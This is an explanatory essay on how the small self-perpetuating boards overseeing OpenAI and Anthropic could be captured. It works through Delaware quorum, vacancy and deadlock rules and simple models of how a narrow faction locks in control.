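# How small self-perpetuating boards that oversee frontier AI companies can be captured

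## What these boards are and what it means to capture one

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are frontier AI companies, meaning they build some of the most capable AI models in existence. Both are businesses with investors, but each has a second body above its usual board of directors whose job is to keep the company to the mission that advanced AI should benefit humanity. At OpenAI this body is the board of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and at Anthropic it is the five-seat Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Both are overseeing boards, meaning boards or groups of trustees, whatever their legal form, whose task is to hold an AI company to a public or safety mission. Both are also self-perpetuating, meaning the sitting members choose the new ones and no outside electorate has a vote.

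These boards are small, so a change in two or three members can alter what a board does and, in time, what the company does.

### The chain of control

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. The directors choose and supervise the chief executive, who hires and directs the staff along with other managers, as Anthropic explains in its description of the trust. In a start-up, the most influential stockholders are usually investment firms. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms ask for board seats in return for their money, and so gain a say over budgets, the hiring and firing of senior managers, and any sale of the company.

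An overseeing board takes the stockholders' place at the top of this chain, in whole or in part. It appoints the company board, the directors who run the AI company. The company board hires the chief executive, who directs the people who train and release the models. So the overseeing board's power is mostly the power to choose people. If trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they would normally have to rely on the directors they had elected to stop it, and replace those directors if they would not. Anthropic expects its company board to make the important decisions and does not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day business.

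This kind of control does not depend on the size of a financial stake. Eldar and Orberg (2026) define nonprofit control as decisive influence over a business, whether through a majority of the votes, the right to appoint the board, or some other mechanism. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held all the rights to appoint the for-profit company's board, even though it owned slightly fewer shares than Microsoft (26% against roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*).

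Those rights let the OpenAI Foundation appoint every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, and replace any of them at any time. The Foundation also appoints its own new directors, rather than having an electorate choose them. In 2026, for example, it announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was joining its board. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) treats OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of business under nonprofit control, and describes the board at the top of such a structure as self-perpetuating.

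The LTBT elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and stockholders elect the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, goes through the seats one by one. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, and sitting trustees choose new ones. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, compare this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to the way a hospital's directors choose new members of their own board.

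### Three legal forms

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit corporation. A nonprofit may make a profit, but it may not pay that profit out to the people who control it. Lawyers call this the nondistribution constraint, and Hwang and Lund take their definition of it from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. The organisation can pay salaries, but it must put whatever it earns beyond its costs back into its work. It has no shareholders. Its directors owe their legal duties to the organisation and its purpose, and the state attorney general is the official who can take them to court. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and others to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, argues that OpenAI's nonprofit directors owe a special duty to the public, and that this duty matters largely because those two officials can enforce it.

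The LTBT is a purpose trust. In the usual kind of trust, trustees look after property for particular people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so someone else needs the right to go to court. For the LTBT, Morley and colleagues name the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. It is slightly odd for these parties to enforce the trust, since the trustees exist to balance the company's commercial interests against the public's.

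OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, or PBCs. A PBC has shareholders and seeks profit like an ordinary company, but under Delaware law its directors balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit written into its charter. The Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* presents this balancing as an obligation, while Anthropic stresses the freedom it gives directors and concedes that the form does not make them directly accountable to the general public. *Not for Private Gain* points out that only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and that shareholders have a financial reason to want it to favour profit. The PBC form alone is therefore a weak guarantee of a safety mission, which depends heavily on the body that oversees the company.

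### Boards without owners

Hansmann's 1980 article, *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, remains the leading economic account of why nonprofits exist. Hwang and Lund summarise it with the example of a hospital. An emergency patient cannot shop around or easily judge the treatment, and a for-profit hospital could exploit that ignorance. A hospital whose controllers cannot pocket the surplus has less reason to, so the patient can trust it more. Hansmann called the underlying problem contract failure. The case for an overseeing board at an AI company is similar, although Anthropic puts it in terms of the public, who may be harmed by a dangerous AI system without having bought or agreed to anything.

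But the rule that earns the patient's trust also leaves a nonprofit without owners, so when its managers misbehave, there are no shareholders to remove them or refuse to re-elect them, as there would be in a company.

The legal scholar Evelyn Brody gave this condition its best-known name when she wrote that most state laws on nonprofits "create agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can give the agent instructions and end the arrangement. *Agents Without Principals* (Brody 1996) makes a milder argument overall than that phrase suggests. It argues that nonprofits and companies had grown alike because shareholders had long since lost effective control to managers. Managers decide in both sectors, by law in nonprofits and in practice in companies. *Members as Monitors* (Arom 2020) argues that companies have since changed, because large institutional investors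 now own much of what scattered individuals used to own, and they watch boards more closely. No comparable change has reached nonprofits. If Arom is right, the two sectors have become less alike again.

Other people might do the monitoring. Arom borrows a test from another legal scholar, David Schizer, under which a useful monitor needs an incentive to watch, information about the organisation, and influence over the people in charge. Donors care how an organisation spends their money, but they have no formal authority over it and are often poorly informed. Beneficiaries may know a lot, but courts rarely let them sue. Regulators have the legal power but usually lack the staff. In a survey of American states and territories, 31% had at most one full-time employee enforcing charity law, and only 19% had ten or more. OpenAI is an exception, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware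 spent most of a year in talks with it before the 2025 restructuring. Very few nonprofits will ever get that much attention, and OpenAI may not get it every year.

*The Principal Problem*, a note in the Virginia Law Review, is more pessimistic. It argues that no group is a suitable principal for a nonprofit, and that suing directors for breach of duty is therefore a poor way to govern one.

A nonprofit's board does not have to be self-perpetuating. Brakman Reiser points out in *Dismembering Civil Society* that most states let the founders choose whether to create a body of members who elect the board and approve major decisions, or to let the directors appoint their own successors.

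### What counts as capture

Capture is a lasting change that leads a board to serve the interests of those it should check, or of one faction, instead of its stated mission. *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders* (Dent, 2014) cites a paper written for the OECD in which Paul Davies warned that boards without strong shareholders are likely to end up "captured" by management. The definition here is somewhat wider because managers are only one of the groups that might want control of an overseeing board.

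Ordinary renewal, honest disagreement and neglect can all be mistaken for capture. When members retire, their replacements bring new opinions, and a board that never changed its mind would be a worse board. Two trustees can both want AI to go well and still disagree about whether a particular model is safe to release, and the one who is outvoted has still lost fairly. Boards can also neglect their duties. Arom cites a study of more than 5,000 American nonprofits in which only 32% of boards were very active in monitoring their organisation's performance. An inattentive board would be easy to take over, but inattention alone doesn't mean that anyone controls it.

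Four questions help to tell these apart: who gained power, which rule let them gain it, whether the board's decisions then moved away from the mission, and whether anyone can still undo the change. The case for capture is strong only when all four answers are worrying.

Appointments and resignations usually leave a record of who gained power. The rule can be harder to find. For example, loops notes that the LTBT's trust agreement is not public. It is hardest to show that decisions moved away from the mission, because the missions are so broad. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On that view, either launching a product early or delaying it could serve the mission. It is better to compare decisions with a specific promise made before the change. *Not for Private Gain* quotes one from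 OpenAI's charter, which said that OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI uses that term for a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. If a board had quietly dropped that promise soon after its members changed, an observer could have cited this as a specific sign that decisions had moved away from the mission.

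We ask whether the change can be undone because a faction that wins one vote but could lose the next has not captured the board. If the faction now chooses every future member, waiting will not help its opponents.

A recent appointment shows how the test works on an ordinary case. In October 2026, Chris Stubbs took one of two empty seats on the LTBT (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Stubbs gained a vote through the trustees' normal power to fill seats, for a one-year term, and like the other trustees is independent of Anthropic's management and investors. It is too early for the appointment to have affected any decision, and so far this is renewal. The second seat had fallen vacant in August, when the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That departure is more concerning, because a trustee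 who might later want a job at the company has a reason to please it. But one departure gives no faction a majority, and it would take a pattern of them to make a case for capture.

### Inside and outside capture

Inside capture happens when a faction of the board, or the managers the board oversees, use the board's own rules to capture it. Managers may already have a formal connection to the board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member of the Foundation's board after the 2025 restructuring, and Anthropic's trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before they choose a new trustee. Both arrangements have a legitimate purpose, since a board that never spoke to the company would know very little about it, but managers could also use them to influence the board.

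Outside capture comes from investors, staff, a parent company or a government. Some outsiders hold legal power over the board. For example, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Others rely on pressure. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave. Within five days of the dismissal, as Fan and Nguyen recount, Altman was chief executive again and most of the board was new.

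Distinguishing the two matters in practice because their remedies differ. Requiring four votes out of five to fill a seat may stop a faction of three, but it does nothing about a staff that is ready to walk out. Shielding a board from all outside control protects it from investors, but it also protects any faction that has taken over the board from within.

Because the members of a self-perpetuating board choose their successors, no hostile bidder or impatient group of shareholders can win control of it in an election. This is also the central difficulty with self-perpetuation, because without voters nobody has the ordinary means to correct a board that goes wrong. Ordinary companies seek a weaker form of this protection against takeover in a staggered board, where directors' terms end in different years, so voters can replace only some of them at once and must wait to replace the rest. KSL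 reports that Anthropic plans a staggered company board after most of its co-founders have left, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms.

Hwang and Lund think the danger is smaller than it sounds. Foundations or charitable trusts control Carlsberg, Rolex and IKEA, and enterprises of this kind have lasted and made money without shareholders in charge. Hwang and Lund attribute this to a sincere purpose, which partly replaces shareholders by giving managers direction, motivating staff, and giving employees and customers a standard to hold the organisation to. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects such bodies to collapse into waste, but a weaker answer to concerns about capture, because Hwang and Lund mainly count profit, good products, decent workplaces and survival as success. An AI company has an overseeing board so that someone can stop a profitable product if it is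 dangerous, and a brewery can succeed by all of those measures for a century without its foundation ever having to do that.

How easily a faction or an outsider could exploit the lack of an electorate depends on the board's rules on quorum, vacancies, board size and removal. The quorum is the smallest number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, so it sets how few people can act for the whole board. The vacancy rules determine who fills an empty seat, and so whether a one-vote majority can appoint more allies. If members can change the size of the board, they can create or eliminate a majority by adding or abolishing seats. The removal rules determine who can dismiss a member, on what grounds and by how many votes.

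## Quorum and voting rules: how few people can decide

A board of five can often act on the votes of two people. Under the usual rules, a meeting is valid once three members attend, and two of those three can pass a motion.

If a board has n seats, a majority quorum is q = floor(n/2) + 1, where "floor" means rounding down. If a majority of those present can pass a motion, the smallest winning vote is floor(q/2) + 1. Some boards instead set their quorum, q, at one third of the seats, rounded up, and the same formula gives the smallest winning vote.

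| Seats | Votes needed if everyone attends | Majority quorum | Smallest winning vote | One-third quorum | Smallest winning vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

As boards grow, the smallest winning vote approaches a quarter of the seats with a majority quorum and a sixth with a one-third quorum.

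These are minimums, and they apply only when attendance is poor. Suppose two members of a five-seat board want something that the other three oppose. The pair wins only if exactly one opponent attends, because that person completes the quorum and is then outvoted two to one. If no opponents attend, there is no quorum. If two attend, the vote is tied and the motion fails, and if all three attend, the pair loses. An opponent's abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because a motion needs a majority of the people present.

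### The legal defaults

Delaware law matters most here because Anthropic and OpenAI's nonprofit are both Delaware corporations. The main rules are in the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*. Under subsection (b), a quorum is a majority of the total number of directors unless the charter or bylaws require more. The bylaws can lower the quorum to one third of the total unless the charter prevents this. Once there is a quorum, a majority of the directors present can decide, unless the charter or bylaws require more.

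Under section 141(f) of Delaware's corporation law, a board can act without meeting only if every member consents in writing or electronically. Section 141(j) loosens the rules for nonstock corporations, which have no shareholders and include most Delaware nonprofits. Their charters can set a quorum below one third and depart from the other rules in section 141. So the number of people needed to control a Delaware nonprofit depends on its charter and bylaws.

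California has a firmer minimum for its nonprofits. According to the text of the code on FindLaw, a quorum is by default a majority of the authorised directors, and the bylaws cannot set it below one fifth of them or two directors, whichever is larger. A board of fifteen could therefore have a quorum of three, and two votes would be enough if a majority of those present decides. California nonprofits can also require a particular director to be present for a quorum, which lets that director prevent a meeting by staying away.

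### Empty seats

Suppose a seven-seat board has three vacancies. If a quorum is a majority of all seats, it is still four, so any one of the four remaining members can prevent a meeting by not attending. If a quorum is a majority of the members in office, three can meet and two of them can pass a motion.

California's wording, "authorized number of directors", clearly refers to board seats, whether or not they are filled. *Why Does Determining A Quorum Have To Be So Complicated?* (2014) contrasts it with Delaware's "total number of directors", which could mean either seats or sitting directors. Delaware's courts have settled on seats. In one case, stockholders enlarged a board from seven seats to ten in 1939, but nobody filled the new seats. Four of the seven directors met in 1944 and issued 75,000 shares. The court held the shares invalid because four was a majority of seven but not of ten.

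In the Northern Mariana Islands, *§ 4465. Quorum and Voting* bases a company's quorum on the number of directors in office just before the meeting if the board can vary in size and the company has not prescribed a number of directors.

In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley*, Judge Laster (2020) applied the Delaware rule to George Farley, the only remaining director on the three-seat board of a small defence-technology company. In 2016 Farley issued himself 25 million shares and approved a $150,000 annual salary for himself. The quorum was two, so he could not hold a valid meeting alone. He could not act by written consent either, because enough directors must sign to form a quorum. When directors are too few for a quorum, they can generally only fill the empty seats.

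The ruling came more than four years after Farley's decisions. Two law firms had worked on issuing the shares without questioning Farley's authority, and the first shareholders to sue did not raise the point. Laster also left open whether the court might still validate the decisions, since the company had the power to issue shares and pay its officers but had not properly authorised these acts. A quorum rule is therefore useful only if someone notices when the board breaks it and has the right to sue. At a self-perpetuating nonprofit, few people outside the board have that right.

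### How trustees decide

Trusts such as the LTBT follow different rules. Under Delaware Code's *§ 3323. Cofiduciaries and co-nonfiduciaries* (2025), when a trust has three or more trustees, a majority can exercise any power the trustees hold jointly, unless the trust's document provides otherwise. The section sets no quorum. By default, three of five trustees must agree however many attend, so two trustees cannot decide alone when others are absent, as two directors could on a corporate board.

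A trustee who disagrees with the majority can avoid liability for its action by delivering a written dissent, but a trustee who stays away can still be liable for failing to take part or for failing to try to prevent a breach of trust.

The Texas Property Code's *Exercise of Powers by Multiple Trustees* lets the remaining trustees act for the trust when there is a vacancy. The Delaware section does not cover vacancies, so founders of a Delaware trust who want a particular rule need to write it into the trust document.

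### Control through two layers

The LTBT elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so three trustees who agree can choose a majority of the company board. They can generally also remove these directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public.

Suppose two of the five trustee seats are empty. If decisions require a majority of all five seats, the three remaining trustees must all agree, so each has a veto. If decisions require only a majority of the trustees in office, two are enough. Even with all five seats filled, two would be enough if the trust document copied the usual corporate rules, because three trustees could meet and two of them could win the vote. The wording of the trust document therefore determines whether two or three people can decide who holds most of the seats on the company board.

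Their control would still be indirect, because directors can refuse to do what a trustee wants. Holding a majority of the seats also doesn't guarantee a majority of the directors present. In October 2026, one of the trust's four seats on the company board was empty, leaving three directors on each side, and loops notes that the chief executive could break a tie.

### Notice, absence and committees

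A majority that expects opposition may try to decide before its opponents can speak. The rule that written consent must be unanimous is a good defence, because one member who refuses to sign can force a meeting. Directors also have a right to know when a meeting is taking place, and Laster notes that a court can undo what a board does at a meeting that was secret or improperly announced. Laster quotes an old explanation for this, that the absent members might have changed the majority's mind.

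Short notice can still favour the majority. Delaware law counts directors on a conference call as present, so a prepared majority can meet quickly, while a director who is ill or travelling cannot vote by proxy. Because nonstock corporations can depart from section 141, a nonprofit's charter may also be able to let a majority, rather than every director, approve actions in writing for the whole board.

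Members can also block a decision by staying away so that the meeting lacks a quorum. On a full board with an odd number of seats and a majority quorum, this gains them nothing, because breaking the quorum takes a majority, which could vote the motion down anyway. A minority can use the tactic when seats are empty or the bylaws set a high quorum. On a five-seat board with two vacancies and a quorum of three, one member can block the other two by not attending. If a full five-seat board needs four members for a quorum, two can block three. A high quorum protects a minority from surprise decisions but also lets that minority stop the board from working.

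The stockholders of Cumberland Farms, a family-owned American chain of convenience stores, had a similar dispute. FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election* describes how two of four siblings refused to attend the 1999 stockholders' meeting, which the company then cancelled. The other two asked a court to step in.

Committees can shrink the deciding group further. Under section 141, a Delaware board can give nearly all of its powers to a committee of one director. For companies formed since July 1996, a majority of a bare quorum can set one up. Three members of a seven-seat board could therefore hand most of the board's work to one of themselves at a meeting that only four attended. A committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law requires stockholders to vote on, but it could decide many of the things an overseeing board cares about,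 such as how to respond to a safety report. A committee's quorum depends on the number of people serving on it, so vacancies make it easier for the remaining members to act.

Trusts have a rough equivalent. Delaware Code's *§ 3343. Authority to allocate trustee duties among multiple trustees* (2025) lets a person who can appoint several trustees divide the trust's powers among them, so some trustees may have no say in a particular decision.

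Conflicts of interest can also reduce the number of people who decide. If most of a Delaware company's directors have a personal interest in a deal, the board can protect the deal from a legal challenge over those conflicts by sending it to a committee of as few as two directors without such an interest. The rule is sensible, but it makes the choice of those directors very important.

### Ties and deadlock

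When an even number of members vote, they can tie, and a tied motion fails. A deadlock therefore favours whoever prefers the status quo, including a chief executive whom half the board wants to dismiss. It can also keep directors in office, because a Delaware director serves until a successor is elected. The Delaware Court of Chancery found that two siblings had remained directors of Cumberland Farms for three years in this way.

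One remedy for tied votes is to give one director a casting vote. This is easy to arrange, because Delaware charters can give some directors more votes than others, and it is much faster than going to court. But the person with the casting vote needs one fewer ally than anyone else to win a vote. If that person is the chief executive, the board finds it harder to overrule the manager it is supposed to supervise.

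Otherwise the members may need a court. Under Delaware Code's *§ 226. Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock*, the Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian to run a company whose directors are deadlocked. The deadlock must be causing or threatening irreparable harm to the business, and the stockholders must be unable to end it themselves. *Chancery Appoints Section 226(a) Custodian* (2017), from the law firm Morris James, describes a case in which the court appointed a custodian after a six-member board split three against three over a business deal and the future of the chief executive.

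In a dispute between TransPerfect's owners, Delaware's Court of Chancery appointed a custodian to sell the whole business, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision. But the court can also refuse to appoint one. Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver* reports a 2022 case in which it refused because the conditions were not met.

This remedy fits overseeing boards badly. If an AI company's own board is deadlocked, the overseeing board can usually end the deadlock without a custodian by replacing directors. If the overseeing board is deadlocked, no higher body can replace its members. Section 226 gives "any stockholder" the right to apply, but a self-perpetuating nonprofit has no stockholders, so it is unclear who could apply. The law does anticipate cases involving charities, in which the applicant must send the attorney general a copy of the application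 within a week. The section covers corporations, so deadlocked trustees would have to ask a court for instructions under trust law instead.

### Consensus

One could reasonably object that these calculations describe situations that seldom arise, since many boards rarely hold a contested vote. Members talk until they agree, and a chair who senses strong opposition may withdraw a proposal. A small group of trustees who respect one another could work for years without needing to know their quorum.

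But consensus is most likely to fail on an oversight board's hardest decisions, such as whether to dismiss a successful chief executive. The rules can also affect decisions that look unanimous, because members who know they would lose a vote have a reason to give way before anyone calls one.

When consensus fails, the people on the losing side may leave. At Applied Energetics, the last two directors disagreed about whether to revive the business, and one resigned. At Cumberland Farms, all five directors from outside the family left during 1999, after the stockholders failed to agree on a new board. Each such departure changes how many votes the remaining members need and leaves a seat to fill.

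## Filling vacancies: how a narrow majority becomes permanent

When someone leaves a self-perpetuating board, the remaining members choose the replacement. Suppose a five-member board usually splits three to two. If one of the two resigns, the three can appoint an ally and outvote the last opponent four to one. Losing one ally then no longer threatens their control, because the other three still have the votes to choose a successor.

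Under section 223 of the Delaware Code, a majority of a corporation's directors then in office can fill an empty seat, even if they are too few for a quorum, unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise. A sole remaining director can do it alone. George Farley, the last director of Applied Energetics, could not validly issue shares alone, but could have used this rule to appoint two allies and then hold a meeting with a quorum.

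Section 223 refers to a majority of the directors in office, whereas ordinary business needs only a majority of those present. On a plain reading, filling the fifth seat takes the votes of three of the four remaining directors, however many attend, so a faction gains nothing by voting when its opponents are away.

Delaware's rules for filling board vacancies used to be stricter. In the Court of Chancery case *Mecleary v. John S. Mecleary, Inc* (1923), a board of nine had two vacancies. The court held that four directors could not fill one of them because four was not a quorum, even though a bylaw directed the remaining directors to elect a successor. Today the same four could fill the seat because they would be a majority of the seven in office. According to the law firm Potter Anderson, a majority of the whole board had to be present to fill a vacancy until 1927, and only stockholders could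 fill newly created seats until 1949. The looser rules spared companies the cost of special stockholders' meetings.

Letting the remaining directors fill a vacancy does little harm to stockholders in an ordinary company, because they can vote on the new director at a later election. A self-perpetuating board has no such election, so a rule designed for temporary appointments produces lasting ones.

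If the directors in office make up less than a majority of the whole board, holders of at least 10% of the voting stock can also ask a court to order an election, which can replace the directors whom the remaining members chose. Fox Rothschild's *DGCL Section 223*, a law firm's guide, calls this remedy invaluable. But nobody can use it at a nonprofit without stockholders, and a five-seat board with one vacancy would not meet the condition anyway. Under section 225, a director who thinks an appointment broke the rules can ask the court to decide whether it was valid, but this doesn't help when the board properly elects a poor candidate.

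Section 223 does not govern the LTBT, which is a trust, but there too the existing members select the new ones.

### A model with two factions

A simple model illustrates how quickly a thin majority can become permanent. Its numbers follow from its assumptions, not from the history of any real board.

Suppose faction A holds three of five seats and faction B holds two. Members always vote with their faction, and every member is equally likely to leave next. The four who remain elect a successor by majority, and each faction can find a loyal candidate. If they split two against two, a coin toss decides whose candidate wins.

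With probability 2/5, the person who leaves belongs to B. A then outnumbers B three to one among the remaining members, so A's candidate wins and the board becomes four to one. This is lock-in, because if one of A's four members later leaves, the other three outvote B's only member and restore the four-to-one majority.

The person who leaves belongs to A with probability 3/5. In that case, the board is tied at two each, and the coin either restores A's three-to-two majority or gives that majority to B. Each outcome has an overall probability of 3/10.

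Let p be the probability that the faction that starts with the majority is the one that eventually locks in. Then

p = 2/5 + (3/10)p + (3/10)(1 − p) = 7/10.

The last term covers the case in which B takes the lead, which leaves A with the smaller faction's chance of winning, 1 − p. Each departure has a 2/5 chance of coming from whichever faction is smaller at the time, so one side locks in after 2.5 departures on average.

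For a board of n = 2r + 1 seats on which one faction leads by a single vote, the same steps give

p = (3r + 1) / (2(2r + 1)), with an average wait of n/r departures.

The last column of the table adds one more assumption, that each member stays for ten years on average and is equally likely to leave in any year.

| Seats | Probability that the initial majority locks in | Average departures before lock-in | Average years before lock-in |
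|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

More seats therefore do little to stop a faction that votes together. They even shorten the wait for a vacancy, since a larger board loses members more often. A larger board helps mainly because a faction of eight is harder to hold together than a faction of three, but the model doesn't include this effect because every member in it stays loyal.

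The risk of lock-in is probably higher than the model predicts, because members who keep losing votes have more reason to leave than members who keep winning them. If q is the probability that the next departure comes from the smaller faction, the initial majority locks in with probability (1 + q)/2, after 1/q departures on average. On the five-seat board, if each minority member is twice as likely to leave as each majority member, q is 4/7. The probability that the initial majority locks in then rises from 0.70 to 0.79, and the average wait falls to 1.75 departures. A minority trustee who resigns in protest may therefore give the majority the vacancy it needs to lock in control.

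### Where the model breaks down

Most boards do not have two fixed factions. Suppose two members usually favour the company, two usually oppose it, and one is independent. If a company-friendly member leaves, the two opponents need the independent's vote to reach three of the four remaining votes. The independent can refuse and insist on a candidate both sides respect. One such person can prevent lock-in as long as they stay on the board, so the choice of their successor is especially important.

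New members who owe their seats to a faction may also come to disagree with it within a year, once they have read the safety reports for themselves. A majority of four to one survives any single departure, but it disappears if two of the four change their minds. Lock-in protects a faction against losing members, but the model does not account for how long those members will keep agreeing.

Members sometimes leave in groups, for example when several resign over the same dispute. If two of A's three members leave together, B outnumbers the remaining A member two to one and can fill both seats. A's three-to-two majority then becomes a four-to-one majority for B, without a coin toss. A faction with a thin majority can therefore lose control through a single event that affects its own members, such as a scandal or a job offer from the company to two like-minded trustees.

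A tied board may also leave the seat empty rather than toss a coin. Under section 223's default, the next departure then decides which side gains control. If it comes from A, B's two members are a majority of the three directors in office and can fill both empty seats. The initial majority still wins with probability 0.7, but one side locks in a majority after only 1.6 departures on average. If appointments instead need three votes however many seats are empty, B's two members cannot fill the seats without the third director's vote, and the board may stay short of members for a long time.

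### Theories of groups that choose their own members

Economists and computer scientists have modeled clubs, committees and boards that elect their own members. In these models, majority rule does not always entrench a faction. *Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2016) represents each person's opinion as a number between 0 and 1. At each step, two candidates with random opinions appear, and every member votes for the one whose opinion is closer to their own.

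If the group keeps growing and admits candidates by majority vote, the candidate closer to the median member wins. The median moves towards the middle of the range of opinions, whatever the founders believed. If it starts on the left, slightly more than half of the new members are to its right, which moves it back towards the middle.

If admission requires consensus, the group fills with extremists instead. Members who disagree with one another all prefer the same candidate only when both candidates are near the same end of the range, so no one is admitted from any other pair. This is surprising, because one might expect a unanimity rule to keep a group moderate.

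Majority rule moderates the group in Alon and colleagues' model but entrenches the majority faction in the two-faction model because the models differ in how candidates are found. Alon and colleagues draw candidates at random, so a majority often has to choose between two people it did not look for. In the two-faction model, the majority can always find a loyal ally. Real boards are closer to the two-faction model when members recruit through people they know. Moderation is also very slow. Alon and colleagues estimate that a group of 500 with its median at 0.25 would have to grow to roughly 200,000 members before the median reached 0.4.

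The paper's model of fixed-size groups is closer to an overseeing board. Each step compares a sitting member with a challenger, as a board might do when a term ends, and the model assumes the worst-case choice of both. Suppose five members hold opinions at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line. If a challenger at 6 seeks the seat of the member at 1, the members at 4 and 5 prefer the challenger. If two votes from the four other members are enough, the challenger wins and the board now runs from 2 to 6. A challenger at 7 can then replace the member at 2 in the same way, and further replacements can move the board any distance in small steps.

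Requiring one more vote prevents this. If three of the four other members must agree, the median member can never move beyond the board's original range by more than twice that range's width. But if replacing someone takes more than about three quarters of the votes, a member whose views fall between two distant camps may be impossible to remove, because no challenger can satisfy enough people in both. Whether an overseeing board should accept this drawback depends on how much it values continuity.

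*Dynamics of Evolving Social Groups* also examines a founder who can veto candidates. Opinions range from 0 to 1, the founder's opinion is 1, and only the candidate closer to 1 can join. If more than half of the members must also prefer that candidate, new members' opinions get closer and closer to 0, the opposite of what the founder wants. This happens because the candidate closer to the founder wins enough support mainly when both candidates are far from the founder. The result assumes that the group keeps growing and admits nobody when a vote fails. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a chief executive who can veto new trustees would always get friendly ones.

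Members of these groups simply vote for people like themselves. More strategic members would also consider how a newcomer will vote later. *Voting for Voters*, by Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, studies this with deliberately simple rules. One member's vote is enough to admit a candidate, nobody leaves, and everyone knows when the group will dissolve. In the simplest version, a member gains one point for each period spent with a friend and loses slightly more than one for each period spent with an enemy.

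A member can benefit from delaying a friend's admission. Suppose a society lasts three periods, and Ann likes Ben, who would use his vote to admit two people she dislikes. If Ann admits Ben at once, she gains three points from his company but loses about four from the two newcomers, who arrive a period later, so she ends up with about minus one. If she waits one period, she ends up with about zero. If she waits until the last period, she gets one point, because Ben has no time to admit anyone.

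Barberà and colleagues also find cases in which a member benefits from admitting an enemy, even though each member can admit any friend without help. Under this voting method, nobody has a reason to vote against their real preferences in a single round, so members who do so must be considering later rounds. The model's assumptions fit a club better than an overseeing board, which has a limited number of seats, loses members and has no planned end, but the incentive to judge candidates by their future votes also applies to boards.

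*Corporate Board Dynamics* (Schmeiser, 2009) models a board with a fixed number of seats. Directors are either insiders, who have financial ties to the company, or independent outsiders. In each period the board chooses between an inside and an outside candidate, and then one existing director retires at random. The retiring director votes on the replacement before leaving, so a majority does not lose control just because one of its members retires.

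Schmeiser considers a three-member board on which insiders benefit from weak supervision of managers and the inside candidate is more useful in the short term. Once insiders hold two seats, they control the board permanently because they keep appointing other insiders, who eventually fill every seat.

When a board has two outsiders and one insider, adding a second insider would bring useful skills, but there is a two-in-three chance that an outsider will then retire and leave insiders in charge. If the skills are valuable enough, the outsiders take the risk, and insiders eventually hold every seat, whatever the board's original makeup. Outsiders take this risk more readily than shareholders would because they expect to retire and will not bear all of the later harm. An overseeing board might face the same choice over a candidate who knows the AI company well and is close to its managers.

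The thesis also tests a rule that outsiders must always hold a majority. The rule changes nothing if the outsiders would have refused the extra insider anyway. It helps shareholders when it blocks an insider whom the outsiders would have accepted but shareholders did not want, and hurts them when it blocks one who was worth the risk. In a version of the model with more randomness, letting only outsiders choose new directors does not fully protect shareholders either, because outsiders can still hire insiders whom shareholders would have rejected.

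Schmeiser relates this work to that of the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, who study clubs and constitutions in which current decisions determine who will hold power later. In their account, members may reject a change they would otherwise welcome because they fear the further changes it would make possible. For this reason, trustees might turn down an excellent candidate whose vote would decide the next two appointments.

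### Who supplies the candidates

Whoever draws up the list of candidates can have more influence than the people who vote. In public companies, for example, shareholders formally elect directors, but Schmeiser notes that the sitting board usually nominates one candidate for each seat and that nearly all candidates run unopposed. Under the voting rule many of these companies used, an unopposed candidate could win with a single vote in favour.

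An overseeing board can end up in the same position without any change in its rules. The LTBT's trustees, for example, consult Anthropic before they choose a new member. If the company only comments on candidates the trustees have found, the trustees keep most of their independence. If managers suggest the names, or quietly discourage the awkward ones, the trustees may vote freely and still choose only from people the managers like. Minutes that record a unanimous vote would not show which of these had happened. Researchers have measured how boards of ordinary companies behave as they fill with co-opted directors, meaning those appointed after the current chief executive took office.

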